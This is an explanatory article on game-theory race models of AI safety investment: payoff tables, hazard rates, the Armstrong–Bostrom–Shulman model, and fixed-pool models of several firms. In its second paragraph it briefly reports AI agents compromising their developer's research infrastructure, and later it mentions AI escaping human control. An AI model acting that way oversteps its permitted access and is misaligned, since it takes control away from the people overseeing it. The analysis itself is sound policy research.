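# Race models of how much competing AI developers invest in safety

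## What is a race model of AI safety investment?

A race model is a game-theory model in which competing AI developers gain from finishing first and can move faster by taking less care. Economists and AI researchers use these models to study how much developers will do for safety voluntarily. Each developer divides its people, computing power and time between making its AI more capable, which moves it ahead in the race, and lowering the chance of a catastrophe (its safety effort), which mostly does not. A rival that puts less effort into safety may therefore finish first.

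Developers can put resources into safety or delay their work for it. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 6 percent of its AI research computing went to safety in a sample week in July, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story. The company called the figure conservative because it had counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability work. Its competitor OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks that summer after finding that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

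Much of the effort that developers divide will soon be automated research labor, which is research done by AI systems in quantities that depend mainly on the computing power available to run them. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer hours than its people worked. By mid-August they supplied 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and by November 5.7, a figure that Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, take from a later OpenAI publication. Running time is a crude measure of research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such counts. Its people also still set the priorities. But the way agents work already involves a trade-off between speed and care. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that Claude spends about 80 percent of its working sessions idle, waiting for a human. A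 company that removes the human from the loop recovers that time but loses a check on the agents' work.

### Games, best responses and equilibrium

In economics, a game consists of a set of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of options. The payoff is a number that measures how much the player values the outcome. If the outcome is uncertain, the payoff is the average of the player's values for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

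Two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth 100. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Each can be careful or fast. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins nine times in ten. But each fast developer independently brings a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. So if only A is fast, A's expected payoff is 90 × 0.8 = 72 and B's is 10 × 0.8 = 8. If both are fast, they avoid catastrophe with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and each has an expected payoff of 50 × 0.64 = 32. The table gives A's payoff first in each cell.

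| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| **A is fast** | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

A player's best response is the option that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B is careful, A does better by being fast (72 against 50). If B is fast, A still does better by being fast (32 against 8). The same is true for B, because the payoffs are symmetric. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this table is for both players to be fast. Each then expects 32, although each would expect 50 if both were careful.

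This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has one option that is best whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when they both choose it than if neither had. The dilemma arises even though each developer knows the probabilities and fully accounts for the danger of losing its own prize.

A developer in that position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Two months later, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. We would expect this in a prisoner's dilemma, but also from a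 company that had simply not decided to slow down yet.

Suppose the danger from each fast developer rises from 20 percent to 50 percent and nothing else changes. Two careful developers still get 50 each. A lone fast developer gets 45 and its careful rival gets 5. Two fast developers get 12.5 each. A developer now does best by being careful if its rival is careful (50 against 45), but still does best by being fast if its rival is fast (12.5 against 5). The game therefore has two equilibria in which neither developer chooses at random, one where both are careful and one where both are fast. Economists call this a coordination game. Both developers prefer the careful equilibrium, but neither wants to be the only careful one.

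In the coordination game with these payoffs, A does better by being careful only if it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to be careful. In the prisoner's dilemma, A earns more by going fast even if it is certain that B will be careful. Credible reassurance can therefore be enough to move two developers from the bad equilibrium of a coordination game to the good one, but in a prisoner's dilemma the payoffs themselves have to change, through something such as a common rule (one limit that binds every developer) with penalties for breaking it.

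The two games are easy to confuse in discussions of AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a paper on antitrust law, quotes a 2019 description by Amanda Askell and colleagues of the race to the bottom on safety as a "collective action problem". They define this as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each "believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate". Both tables can fit this definition. In the second, developers who expect the others to defect are right to believe that they should defect too. They would cooperate if they came to expect cooperation, whereas developers in the first table would still defect.

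Competition alone does not determine which game the developers are playing. In the example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game once the danger from each fast developer passes about 44 percent. Above 80 percent, a developer does best by being careful whatever its competitors do, so the dilemma disappears. Changing the prize or the advantage from speed would move both thresholds. Much of the disagreement among race models is about which of these games developers are in.

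### Hazard and externality

In the table, a catastrophe happens once or not at all. Many models instead spread the risk over time using a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has happened yet. With a hazard of 1 percent a month, the chance of surviving twelve months is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886, so the chance of a catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's risk applies only if no catastrophe has happened in the months before it. Over ten years, the same hazard gives about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

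When time runs continuously and the hazard changes, modellers write it as λ(t), and the probability of no catastrophe up to time T is

$$\Pr(\text{no catastrophe by } T) = \exp\left(-\int_0^T \lambda(t)\,dt\right).$$

The integral adds up the hazard over the whole period, so an hour at a high hazard adds more than an hour at a low one. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this formula in a model of two competing AI firms. The model includes a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations and rises at a fixed rate. The hazard is zero while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the threshold. When that capability exceeds the threshold, the hazard is positive and never falls as the gap widens.

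In this setup, the hazard depends on capability relative to safety, so a firm that pauses development while above the threshold still runs a risk until safety catches up. One could instead attach the risk to building each new system, in which case a pause would end the risk at once. Neither treatment is obviously right for AI. A dangerous system that a company is already using stays dangerous after the company stops training its successor, but some risks surely arise mainly in training new systems.

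An externality is a cost or benefit that one party's choice brings to others and that the party ignores when choosing. In the first table, if A switches from careful to fast while B stays careful, A gains 22 and B loses 42. Of B's loss, 40 comes from A becoming more likely to win the prize. The other 2 comes from the danger, since B could still expect to win 10 and there is now a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe wipes that out. This loss of 2 is a hazard externality, the part of the risk a developer creates that falls on others and that it therefore ignores.

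Two units is a small amount, but the table includes only the developers. Suppose a catastrophe would also cause the public a loss of 1,000. A would then gain 22 by going fast, while imposing an expected loss of 200 on people who are not players in the game. An agreement between A and B would not necessarily solve this, since they might still accept more risk than the public would.

### What a modeller has to decide

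Every race model depends on a few choices its builder makes before doing any mathematics. Two careful modellers can reach opposite conclusions because they made different choices.

The players in a race model may be companies, governments or an unspecified number of research teams. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximizing firms, and suggest that their analysis might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Treating a company or a government as a single agent with a single aim is a simplification. A company's safety staff and shareholders may want different things, and a government contains many more groups whose aims may differ.

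A race model also specifies what the winner gets. In the simplest case there is a finish line and a prize, which is whatever the winner gains over the losers. The modeller must also set the race's decisiveness, which is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. In the table above, decisiveness was set by giving a lone fast developer a nine-in-ten chance. Some models add enmity, which measures how much worse a developer finds a rival's success than its own. The example had no enmity beyond the lost prize, because a loser got zero whoever won. A developer that thought its rival's victory a disaster would have a negative payoff from losing, and so more reason to hurry.

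Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finish line. Each firm earns profit continuously, and its profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Whether this model or a race for a single prize fits AI better depends on whether an early lead lasts. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry expectation that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. If that happens, a single prize may be a fair approximation even without a finish line.

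The modeller must also specify whom a catastrophe harms. It might harm only the developer responsible, as a ruinous lawsuit would, or it might harm every rival too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits and has no other effect on them. Harm to the public, however large, doesn't affect either firm's decisions unless the modeller assumes that the firms care about it or are legally liable for it.

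Race models also make an assumption about what rivals can see of one another, and it is probably the one on which facts are hardest to get. A developer may know exactly how far its rivals have come, know only its own position, or see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh begin with firms that observe each other's capability at every moment, then study a variant in which firms see each other's progress only after a fixed delay. The real situation is closer to the variant. When METR examined Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, the company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stated purpose was to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

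Finally, a modeller must decide whether developers can change their speed later. In the table, they choose once, at the same moment. The first AI race model, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2013, also has a single round of choices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can set any speed from zero to full at every instant. They may race, which means developing at full speed, or pace, which means slowing so that safety can keep up. A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives a speed for every situation that might arise. The test for equilibrium is stricter than in a one-round game, because no firm may gain by departing from its rule at any point, including points that the firms never expect to reach. A modeller can use this test to check whether threats such as "if you speed up, so will I" are believable.

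A single speed for each company, even one that can vary, cannot show that a company has slowed one project while speeding up another. In August 2026 OpenAI put new security restrictions on its Astra model. In the following week, the processors allotted to Astra-class work fell by 59 percent within the training workloads that OpenAI analyzed. Increases for other models offset about 85 percent of that drop, so a modeller who recorded the week as a slowdown would need to specify which work had slowed.

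AI race models take much of their structure from the models of patent races that economists developed from 1979 through the 1980s. In the early patent models, each firm made a single investment choice, while in later ones firms watched their rivals' progress and responded to it. AI race models mainly add the possibility that the research itself causes a catastrophe, which even the winner may not survive.

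## Why would a developer cut safety to win?

The two developers in the earlier example could only be careful or fast. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets any number of teams choose any level of care and calculates how far competition lowers it. The paper was first a technical report at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in a journal in 2016. Modellers still build on it, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits it with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

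### The rules of the race

There are n teams, each trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, which represents how quickly it could build it without precautions. Each team's capability is random, with all values from 0 to μ equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

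A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, while at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster, as in the earlier example. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Enmity is also the size of the prize, because a team gets e more if it succeeds than if a rival does.

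"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because two AI companies on cordial terms could have a high e if the winner would take the whole market. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives two reasons why e might be high. The first is that the rivals may already be enemies. The United States took risks in building the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and presumably it would have taken fewer in a race against Britain. The second is that the technology may be so powerful that coming second is dangerous in itself, which is not true of a slightly better fighter jet.

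The other important number is μ, which measures how much teams differ in capability relative to how much safety lowers their scores. Total safety lowers a team's score by exactly one point. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes μ as the difficulty of building the AI relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe. The average capability gap between two teams is μ/3. If μ is 0.3, the average gap is 0.1, and a small cut in safety closes it. If μ is 30, the average gap is 10, and a team that abandons every precaution gains only one point.

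Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, gives two examples of how safety measures might put a developer at a disadvantage. A method for controlling an AI might take six months to design and test after the rest of the system works, or it might make the AI run a hundred times slower. A developer with a narrow lead might lose it by accepting either.

But if a team wins without taking any precautions, the result is a disaster. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book, describes safety precautions as a penalty on performance. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on the book, points out that if they were only a penalty, nobody would take any, with or without competition. Competing teams still take some precautions because the winner has to live with the result. A team would often accept a lower chance of winning in return for a good outcome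 if it does win.

### When no team knows who is ahead

One possible assumption is that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. The assumption is harder to defend for companies that now test each new model against their rivals' models on the same benchmarks.

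Because the teams can't tell themselves apart, we can look for an equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level s. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others keep theirs at s.

The cut makes the team win only if it would otherwise have lost to its best rival by less than ε. The team's own capability is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length μ, so the chance of this is ε/μ. Winning instead of losing raises the team's payoff from (1 − e)s to s, a gain of es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.

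Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now less likely to succeed by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{es}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en}.$$

If this is above 1, then s = 1, because even at total safety a cut loses the developer more than it gains. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

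Each team gains by cutting safety when it is above the equilibrium level. Below that level, the prize is so unlikely to survive that it is not worth chasing, so each team gains by adding precautions. Competition therefore lowers safety to the equilibrium level, which is above zero whenever μ is.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives s = 0.5. If both start at total safety, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. One team can raise its expected payoff to 0.54 by lowering its safety to about 0.82. The other team's best reply is to lower its own safety to about 0.70. The best reply to that is 0.62, then 0.57, and the replies approach 0.5. When both teams are at 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, half of what it had at the start. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium this way, with each one reducing its precautions a little in response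 to the others.

### When each team knows only its own capability

Now each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. Its strategy is a rule, s(x), that sets its safety level according to its capability. We assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable team then wins, so a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all n − 1 rivals have lower capability.

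The calculation is the same as before. If the team cuts its safety by ε, it loses ε times its probability of winning. It gains es times the extra chance of winning, which depends on how closely the rivals' scores crowd around its own. The chance that the best rival's capability is within a small distance of x is that distance times (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/μⁿ⁻¹. But scores lie closer together than capabilities do, because more capable teams also choose more safety. A rival that is one unit more capable is only 1 − s′(x) units ahead in score, where s′(x) is the rate at which safety rises with capability. We therefore divide the extra chance by 1 − s′(x). Setting the gain equal to the loss and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves

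$$e\,(n-1)\,s(x) = x\,\bigl(1-s'(x)\bigr).$$

A rule that makes safety proportional to capability, s(x) = kx, solves this equation if k = 1/(e(n − 1) + 1). So

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1},$$

again with a maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability.

The weakest teams take the largest risks. A strong team already has a good chance of winning, and every cut to safety endangers that likely success. A weak team has little to lose, and a small cut raises its slim chance of winning by a large proportion.

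### When every team knows every capability

With full information, only the two most capable teams matter. Call the difference between their capabilities Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing less than s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays only if s − Δ is larger than (1 − e)s, which means only if s is larger than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose

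$$s_{\text{top}}=\frac{\Delta}{e},$$

up to a maximum of 1, and no more without inviting a challenge.

Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and e = 0.5. It chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to set its own safety level below 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of slightly less than 0.3. If it loses, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so it has no reason to cut safety to win. With e = 1, a leader with the same lead chooses a safety level of only 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70 percent of the time.

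Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the same result for the leader in a more general model, and also find that the second team's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. Unless the leader is already completely safe, this makes the two teams' scores equal. The leader wins, but would fall behind if it took any further precaution.

### How likely is a disaster?

To find the overall risk, one averages the winner's 1 − s over all the capabilities that the teams might turn out to have. Without information there is nothing to average, and the risk is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. For private information, write K for en − e + 1, the capability at which a team becomes completely safe. The risk is

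$$1-\frac{n\mu}{(n+1)K}\ \text{ if }\mu<K,\qquad \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{K}{\mu}\right)^{n}\ \text{ if }\mu\ge K.$$

For public information, it is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}\ \text{ if }\mu<e,\qquad 1-\frac{\mu^{n+1}-(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{(n+1)\,e\,\mu^{n}}\ \text{ if }\mu\ge e.$$

For example, if there are two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, then K = 2. The chance of disaster is 1/3 under private information and 1 − 7/12 = 5/12 under public information. The table gives the chance of disaster, in percent, for this case and five others.

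| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33.3 | 41.7 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60.0 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 55.6 | 41.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.7 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 26.5 |

The absolute numbers mean little, since nobody knows what μ or e is for AI. The comparisons between them are more useful.

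### Enmity and the value of skill

In this model, more enmity never makes the race safer and usually makes it more dangerous. With two teams and μ = 1, lowering enmity, e, from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 50 percent to zero without information, from 67 to 56 percent with private information, and from 67 to 42 percent with public information. This is because, as the first derivation shows, enmity multiplies what a team gains by overtaking a rival but doesn't affect what it loses when its own AI becomes less safe.

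In the no-information formula, enmity (e) and the number of teams (n) appear only as a product, so halving the enmity among four teams does as much good as removing two of them. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust between nations and groups, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Bova and colleagues show that a binding promise to share the winnings would have the same effect on the teams' choices.

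A larger μ makes the race safer because cutting safety then does less to improve a team's chance of winning. With two teams and e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 eliminates the risk when no team has information and halves it when information is private. Near μ = 0, skill hardly matters and the least cautious team wins, so in the only equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

μ is harder to change, because it depends mostly on the technology. Armstrong and colleagues propose favoring research approaches in which taking risks gains a developer little. Bostrom describes how openness about AI research works against this. If developers publish their algorithms and code, they differ mainly in data and computing power, and more of them come close to the front. In the model's terms, this lowers μ.

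### Why ignorance is safest

The risk is lower without information than in either of the other cases, for any number of teams, any positive enmity and any positive μ. Armstrong and colleagues call this result surprising.

Developers cut safety in large part because their scores are close together. Teams that know nothing about capabilities all choose the same level of safety, so their scores are as spread out as their capabilities. A team that knows it is strong gives up part of its advantage to take more precautions. This brings its score closer to those of weaker teams, which then gain more from each cut in safety.

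Under private information, the effect is large enough to halve every team's safety in the earlier example of two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1. If scores were as spread out as capabilities, the private-information equation would give s(x) = x, and the winner's safety would average two-thirds, more than the one-half that ignorant teams choose. But scores are twice as close together as capabilities, which brings the winner's average down to one-third. Under public information, the top two scores are equal whenever the lead is too small to allow total safety, so the crowding is as strong as it can be.

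Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the enmity e and on μ. At e = 1, they are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous beyond that. At any lower enmity, public information is safer when μ is small and more dangerous when μ is large. When μ is large, a disaster under private information requires the winner, and therefore every team, to have low capability, and the chance of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Under public information, a disaster requires only that one rival be close behind the leader, and the chance of that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. The comparison changes again when a small lead no longer guarantees victory.

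I am cautious about reading this as advice to keep developers uninformed. The safest case requires teams that don't know their own capability, which a company cannot easily arrange. Secrecy between rivals is more practical, but Armstrong and colleagues note that it can also hinder the trust that agreements need.

### How more teams can lower the risk

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous under public information, and also under no information once there are enough teams for them to cut safety at all. Under private information, adding teams can lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five.

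Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams of low capability take risks when information is private, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. Their explanation leaves out that having more rivals also makes each team less careful. The threshold of capability below which a team takes risks rises from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five, and the chance that the winner has taken some risk rises from 14 percent to 24 percent. But the size of that risk falls, because when the best of five teams is below the threshold, it is usually close to it and so almost completely safe. On average, a winner below the threshold causes a disaster one time in three with two teams, but only one time in six with five.

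The benefit doesn't last as the number of teams grows. With the same e and μ, the risk is about 3.1 percent for three or four teams, 4.0 percent for five, 6.4 percent for six and 12.5 percent for seven. The benefit also disappears under public information, where going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams to merge. Splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and its halves would have to forget each other's capabilities.

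### The assumptions behind the results

Armstrong and colleagues repeat these findings in the 2016 journal version, but they add in its abstract that the results should guide policy only if they persist "in more realistic models", a condition the original lacks. Four simplifications matter most.

The model has one prize, which goes to whoever finishes first. A developer that comes second, a week behind the winner, gets the same 1 − e as one that comes last. If a close second were worth nearly as much as first place, a developer would have little reason to cut safety to avoid it.

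The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. This assumption produces its most extreme prediction. Two teams that know they are equally capable (Δ = 0) both abandon all precautions, so disaster is certain. If they shared any positive level of safety, either team could guarantee victory by being slightly less careful. If a slightly higher score made winning only slightly more likely, neither team would abandon all precautions. Teams without information are more restrained for a similar reason, as they don't know whether a small cut in safety will make any difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues call the assumption strong because it leaves out the luck involved in research, and in their own model a higher score only makes victory more likely.

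Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once. The ratchet is a plausible story about how teams might reach the equilibrium, but the model doesn't include any such process. A team cannot become more careful when its system starts to behave alarmingly. It also cannot promise to stay careful for as long as its rivals do, which is how competitors in many other settings avoid ruinous contests. Letting teams revise their choices could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on what they see and how fast they can respond.

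Finally, Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Their defense is almost a matter of definition, because a careless team that builds a disastrous AI before anyone else has won the race. This defense works if the danger arises when the first powerful AI starts running, but it is weaker if teams run dangerous experiments along the way, because the losers' experiments can go wrong too. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this, and find that teams invest less in safety when the loser's precautions also count.

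The scoring rule also rests on the assumption that every bit of safety slows a team by the same amount. In comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, Miles Brundage doubted that safety and capability were so separate in practice. Customers might reward careful companies, and an AI that works closely with people might need to be safe to be useful. If so, some precautions would raise a team's score, and even a team that cared only about winning would take them.

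## Do more competitors mean less safety?

In the 2013 model, every added team brings its own capability into the race. This usually raises the risk, though it may not when teams know only their own capability. But if a government breaks up an AI company, there are more competitors with the same total number of chips and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study what happens when more firms share a fixed pool of resources. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety.

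The paper finds that splitting the pool among more firms moves resources toward speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it does. There is also a critical number of firms above which the expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, describe the paper as adding market structure to the single-round race of Armstrong and colleagues.

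### An example with a fixed pool

A simplified example can produce both results. Its numbers are invented, and its equations are not Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' own. Each of n identical firms spends a fraction f of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. If a firm wins, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability f. If the winner avoids catastrophe, it gains 100 and the other firms get nothing. If there is a catastrophe, every firm loses 100.

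Let R be the yearly rate at which a firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed, so that spending a fraction f gives a rate of fR. Firms discount future payoffs at a rate r of 10 percent a year. Firm i's expected payoff is then

$$U_i = 100\cdot\frac{f_iR\,(1-f_i)-\sum_j f_jR\,f_j}{r+\sum_j f_jR}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the rate at which firm i wins safely. The sum is the rate at which any firm, including i, wins and causes a catastrophe. The denominator accounts for the wait before a firm wins.

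By spending slightly more on speed, a firm becomes more likely to win and brings AGI closer, but its own AGI becomes more dangerous. In equilibrium these effects balance. If all firms choose the same f, that happens when

$$f=\frac{r+(n-1)fR}{4r+(3n-1)fR}.$$

Suppose the industry would reach AGI at a rate of 1.2 a year if it spent its whole pool of resources on speed. Each of the n firms then has R = 1.2/n, and solving for f gives the following.

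| Firms | Share spent on speed, which is also the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe | Average wait for AGI | Average value of AGI's arrival to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7% | 6.1 years | +73 |
| 2 | 21.9% | 3.8 years | +17 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 3.3 years | 0 |
| 4 | 26.6% | 3.1 years | −8 |
| 6 | 28.1% | 3.0 years | −16 |

A firm with no rivals spends on speed only to get the prize sooner, but a firm with even one rival can also gain by winning the prize before its rival does. The smaller a firm's share of the total effort, the more of its gain from speeding up comes at its rivals' expense.

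The last column averages over winning and losing, and equals 100(1 − f)/n − 100f. It falls as the number of firms grows, because each firm wins less often and the winner is less careful. The critical number of firms here is three.

### Why firms race when they expect to lose by it

With four firms, each loses 8 on average when AGI arrives, so all four would be better off if nobody ever built it. After discounting, a firm that races expects to lose about 6. But if it spent nothing on speed while the other three carried on as before, it would expect to lose about 19, because it would give up its chance of the prize and still face most of the risk.

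Dziuda gives the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the authors work. She says that because a catastrophe would also affect firms that stay out of the race, they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The article suggests this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

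*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It treats investment in AGI as an option that a firm can exercise now or later. In what it calls a "suicide region", competition forces firms to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect a loss. The model is meant for races in which the winner takes a substantial prize and later arrivals gain little.

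Both arguments assume that a catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that had quit. If quitting protected a firm, firms in the example would leave until only three remained, and none would race at a loss. A company can avoid lawsuits over its own product by withdrawing it, but doing so doesn't protect the company from a rival's AI that escapes human control.

### Why extra resources can raise or lower the risk

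Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always brings forward AGI's expected arrival. Whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe, given that AGI arrives, depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each firm can then do more safety work alongside its capability work.

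The example shows one reason the sign changes. With two firms, AGI's arrival is worth 17 to each, so they spend on speed partly to get the prize sooner. If their resources double, AGI will arrive soon anyway, and they gain less by hurrying it. Each firm then moves some resources to safety, and the risk falls from 21.9 to 21.2 percent.

With six firms, AGI's arrival is bad for each of them on average, so each has some reason to hold back and postpone it. If resources double, holding back postpones AGI by less, so they hold back less and the risk rises from 28.1 to 28.7 percent. With exactly three firms, the arrival date doesn't matter to them, and the risk stays at 25 percent. Doubling resources roughly halves the average wait for AGI in both cases.

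These changes in risk are small, and their direction depends on the example's assumption that danger depends on the share of resources the winner spent on safety. If danger depended on the amount spent, a richer firm would be safer even with the same split, and extra resources would still reduce the risk with somewhat more firms in the race.

### What stays the same when a competitor arrives?

Claiming that more competitors raise the risk is incomplete without specifying what resources a new competitor adds. A company formed by breaking up another divides existing resources, while one that raises new money and builds new data centers adds to them. If chips are scarce, though, even a well-funded new company may mostly take chips from the others, which is close to the case of a fixed pool.

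In the example, whether new firms bring their own resources affects the date more than the risk. If two firms share the pool equally and four more of the same size join with their own resources, the risk rises to 28.9 percent, slightly more than the 28.1 percent that results from splitting the original pool six ways. But the average wait falls to about one year instead of three.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that every lab has its own computing power and shows that the effect of adding a lab also depends on how much hazard each lab contributes. One possible assumption is that the industry's total hazard at any given common speed stays the same however many labs there are, so each of N labs contributes one Nth of it. Adding a lab then reduces every other lab's contribution, so each has less reason to slow down and they all race at least as hard as before.

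The other option is to hold the hazard per lab constant, so each added lab adds danger. Labs may then race less hard as their number grows. A newcomer gives each lab one more rival to take the prize from, but it also reduces each lab's expected winnings relative to the business the lab would keep even if it lost the race. A catastrophe would destroy that business. If the prize is worth three times as much as one lab's business, the prize creates the strongest incentive to race when there are three labs, and the incentive weakens as more join. Total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates, because more labs could cause an accident, but the paper does not present this as a general theorem.

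It seems better to hold the hazard per developer constant if losing developers can also cause a catastrophe. If only the winner can, as Armstrong and colleagues assume, additional losers affect the risk only by changing how careful the winner is.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before the joint paper. Players in the model compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger requires at least two competitors, but adding more makes them less reckless. Both results can be correct because these players choose how far to take a dangerous activity rather than dividing a fixed industry pool between speed and safety.

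The number of firms may also matter less if they can watch each other and respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms that see each other's decisions immediately never develop past a certain threshold, because each knows that if it stops there, its rival will stop too. Fudenberg and Koh note that the argument extends to any number of firms. The threshold could still vary with the number of firms, since it depends on how much profit a firm gains by pulling ahead.

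*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares competing firms with firms that maximize their joint profit. It finds that the first-mover advantage can cause competing firms to deploy AI too early, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay entry to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost, in which case too few enter.

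### Mergers, resource limits, commitments and a public developer

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, resource regulation, commitment devices and cautious public entry can each improve welfare in some environments. The effects of resource limits depend most on the environment. A cap on computing power delays AGI whether there are many firms or few, but it makes AGI safer when there are many and can make it more dangerous when there are few. Dziuda therefore favors considering a combination of policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

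In the example, if four firms merge into two and keep all their resources, the risk falls from 26.6 to 21.9 percent and the average wait rises from 3.1 to 3.8 years. If a regulator instead closes two of the four and their resources go unused, the risk falls only to 22.7 percent, but the wait rises to 7.3 years. Merging looks better if only the chance of catastrophe on arrival matters, but closure may be better if society could use the extra years to prepare.

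Even if all AI developers merged into one firm, that firm would be less careful than the public would want. The preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) separates the loss from early release into two parts. One comes from the rush to be first and disappears when there is only one firm. The other comes from harm to the public, which even a monopolist ignores. Qi still finds that each additional developer makes the race worse, and sees a real conflict between antitrust policy and safety.

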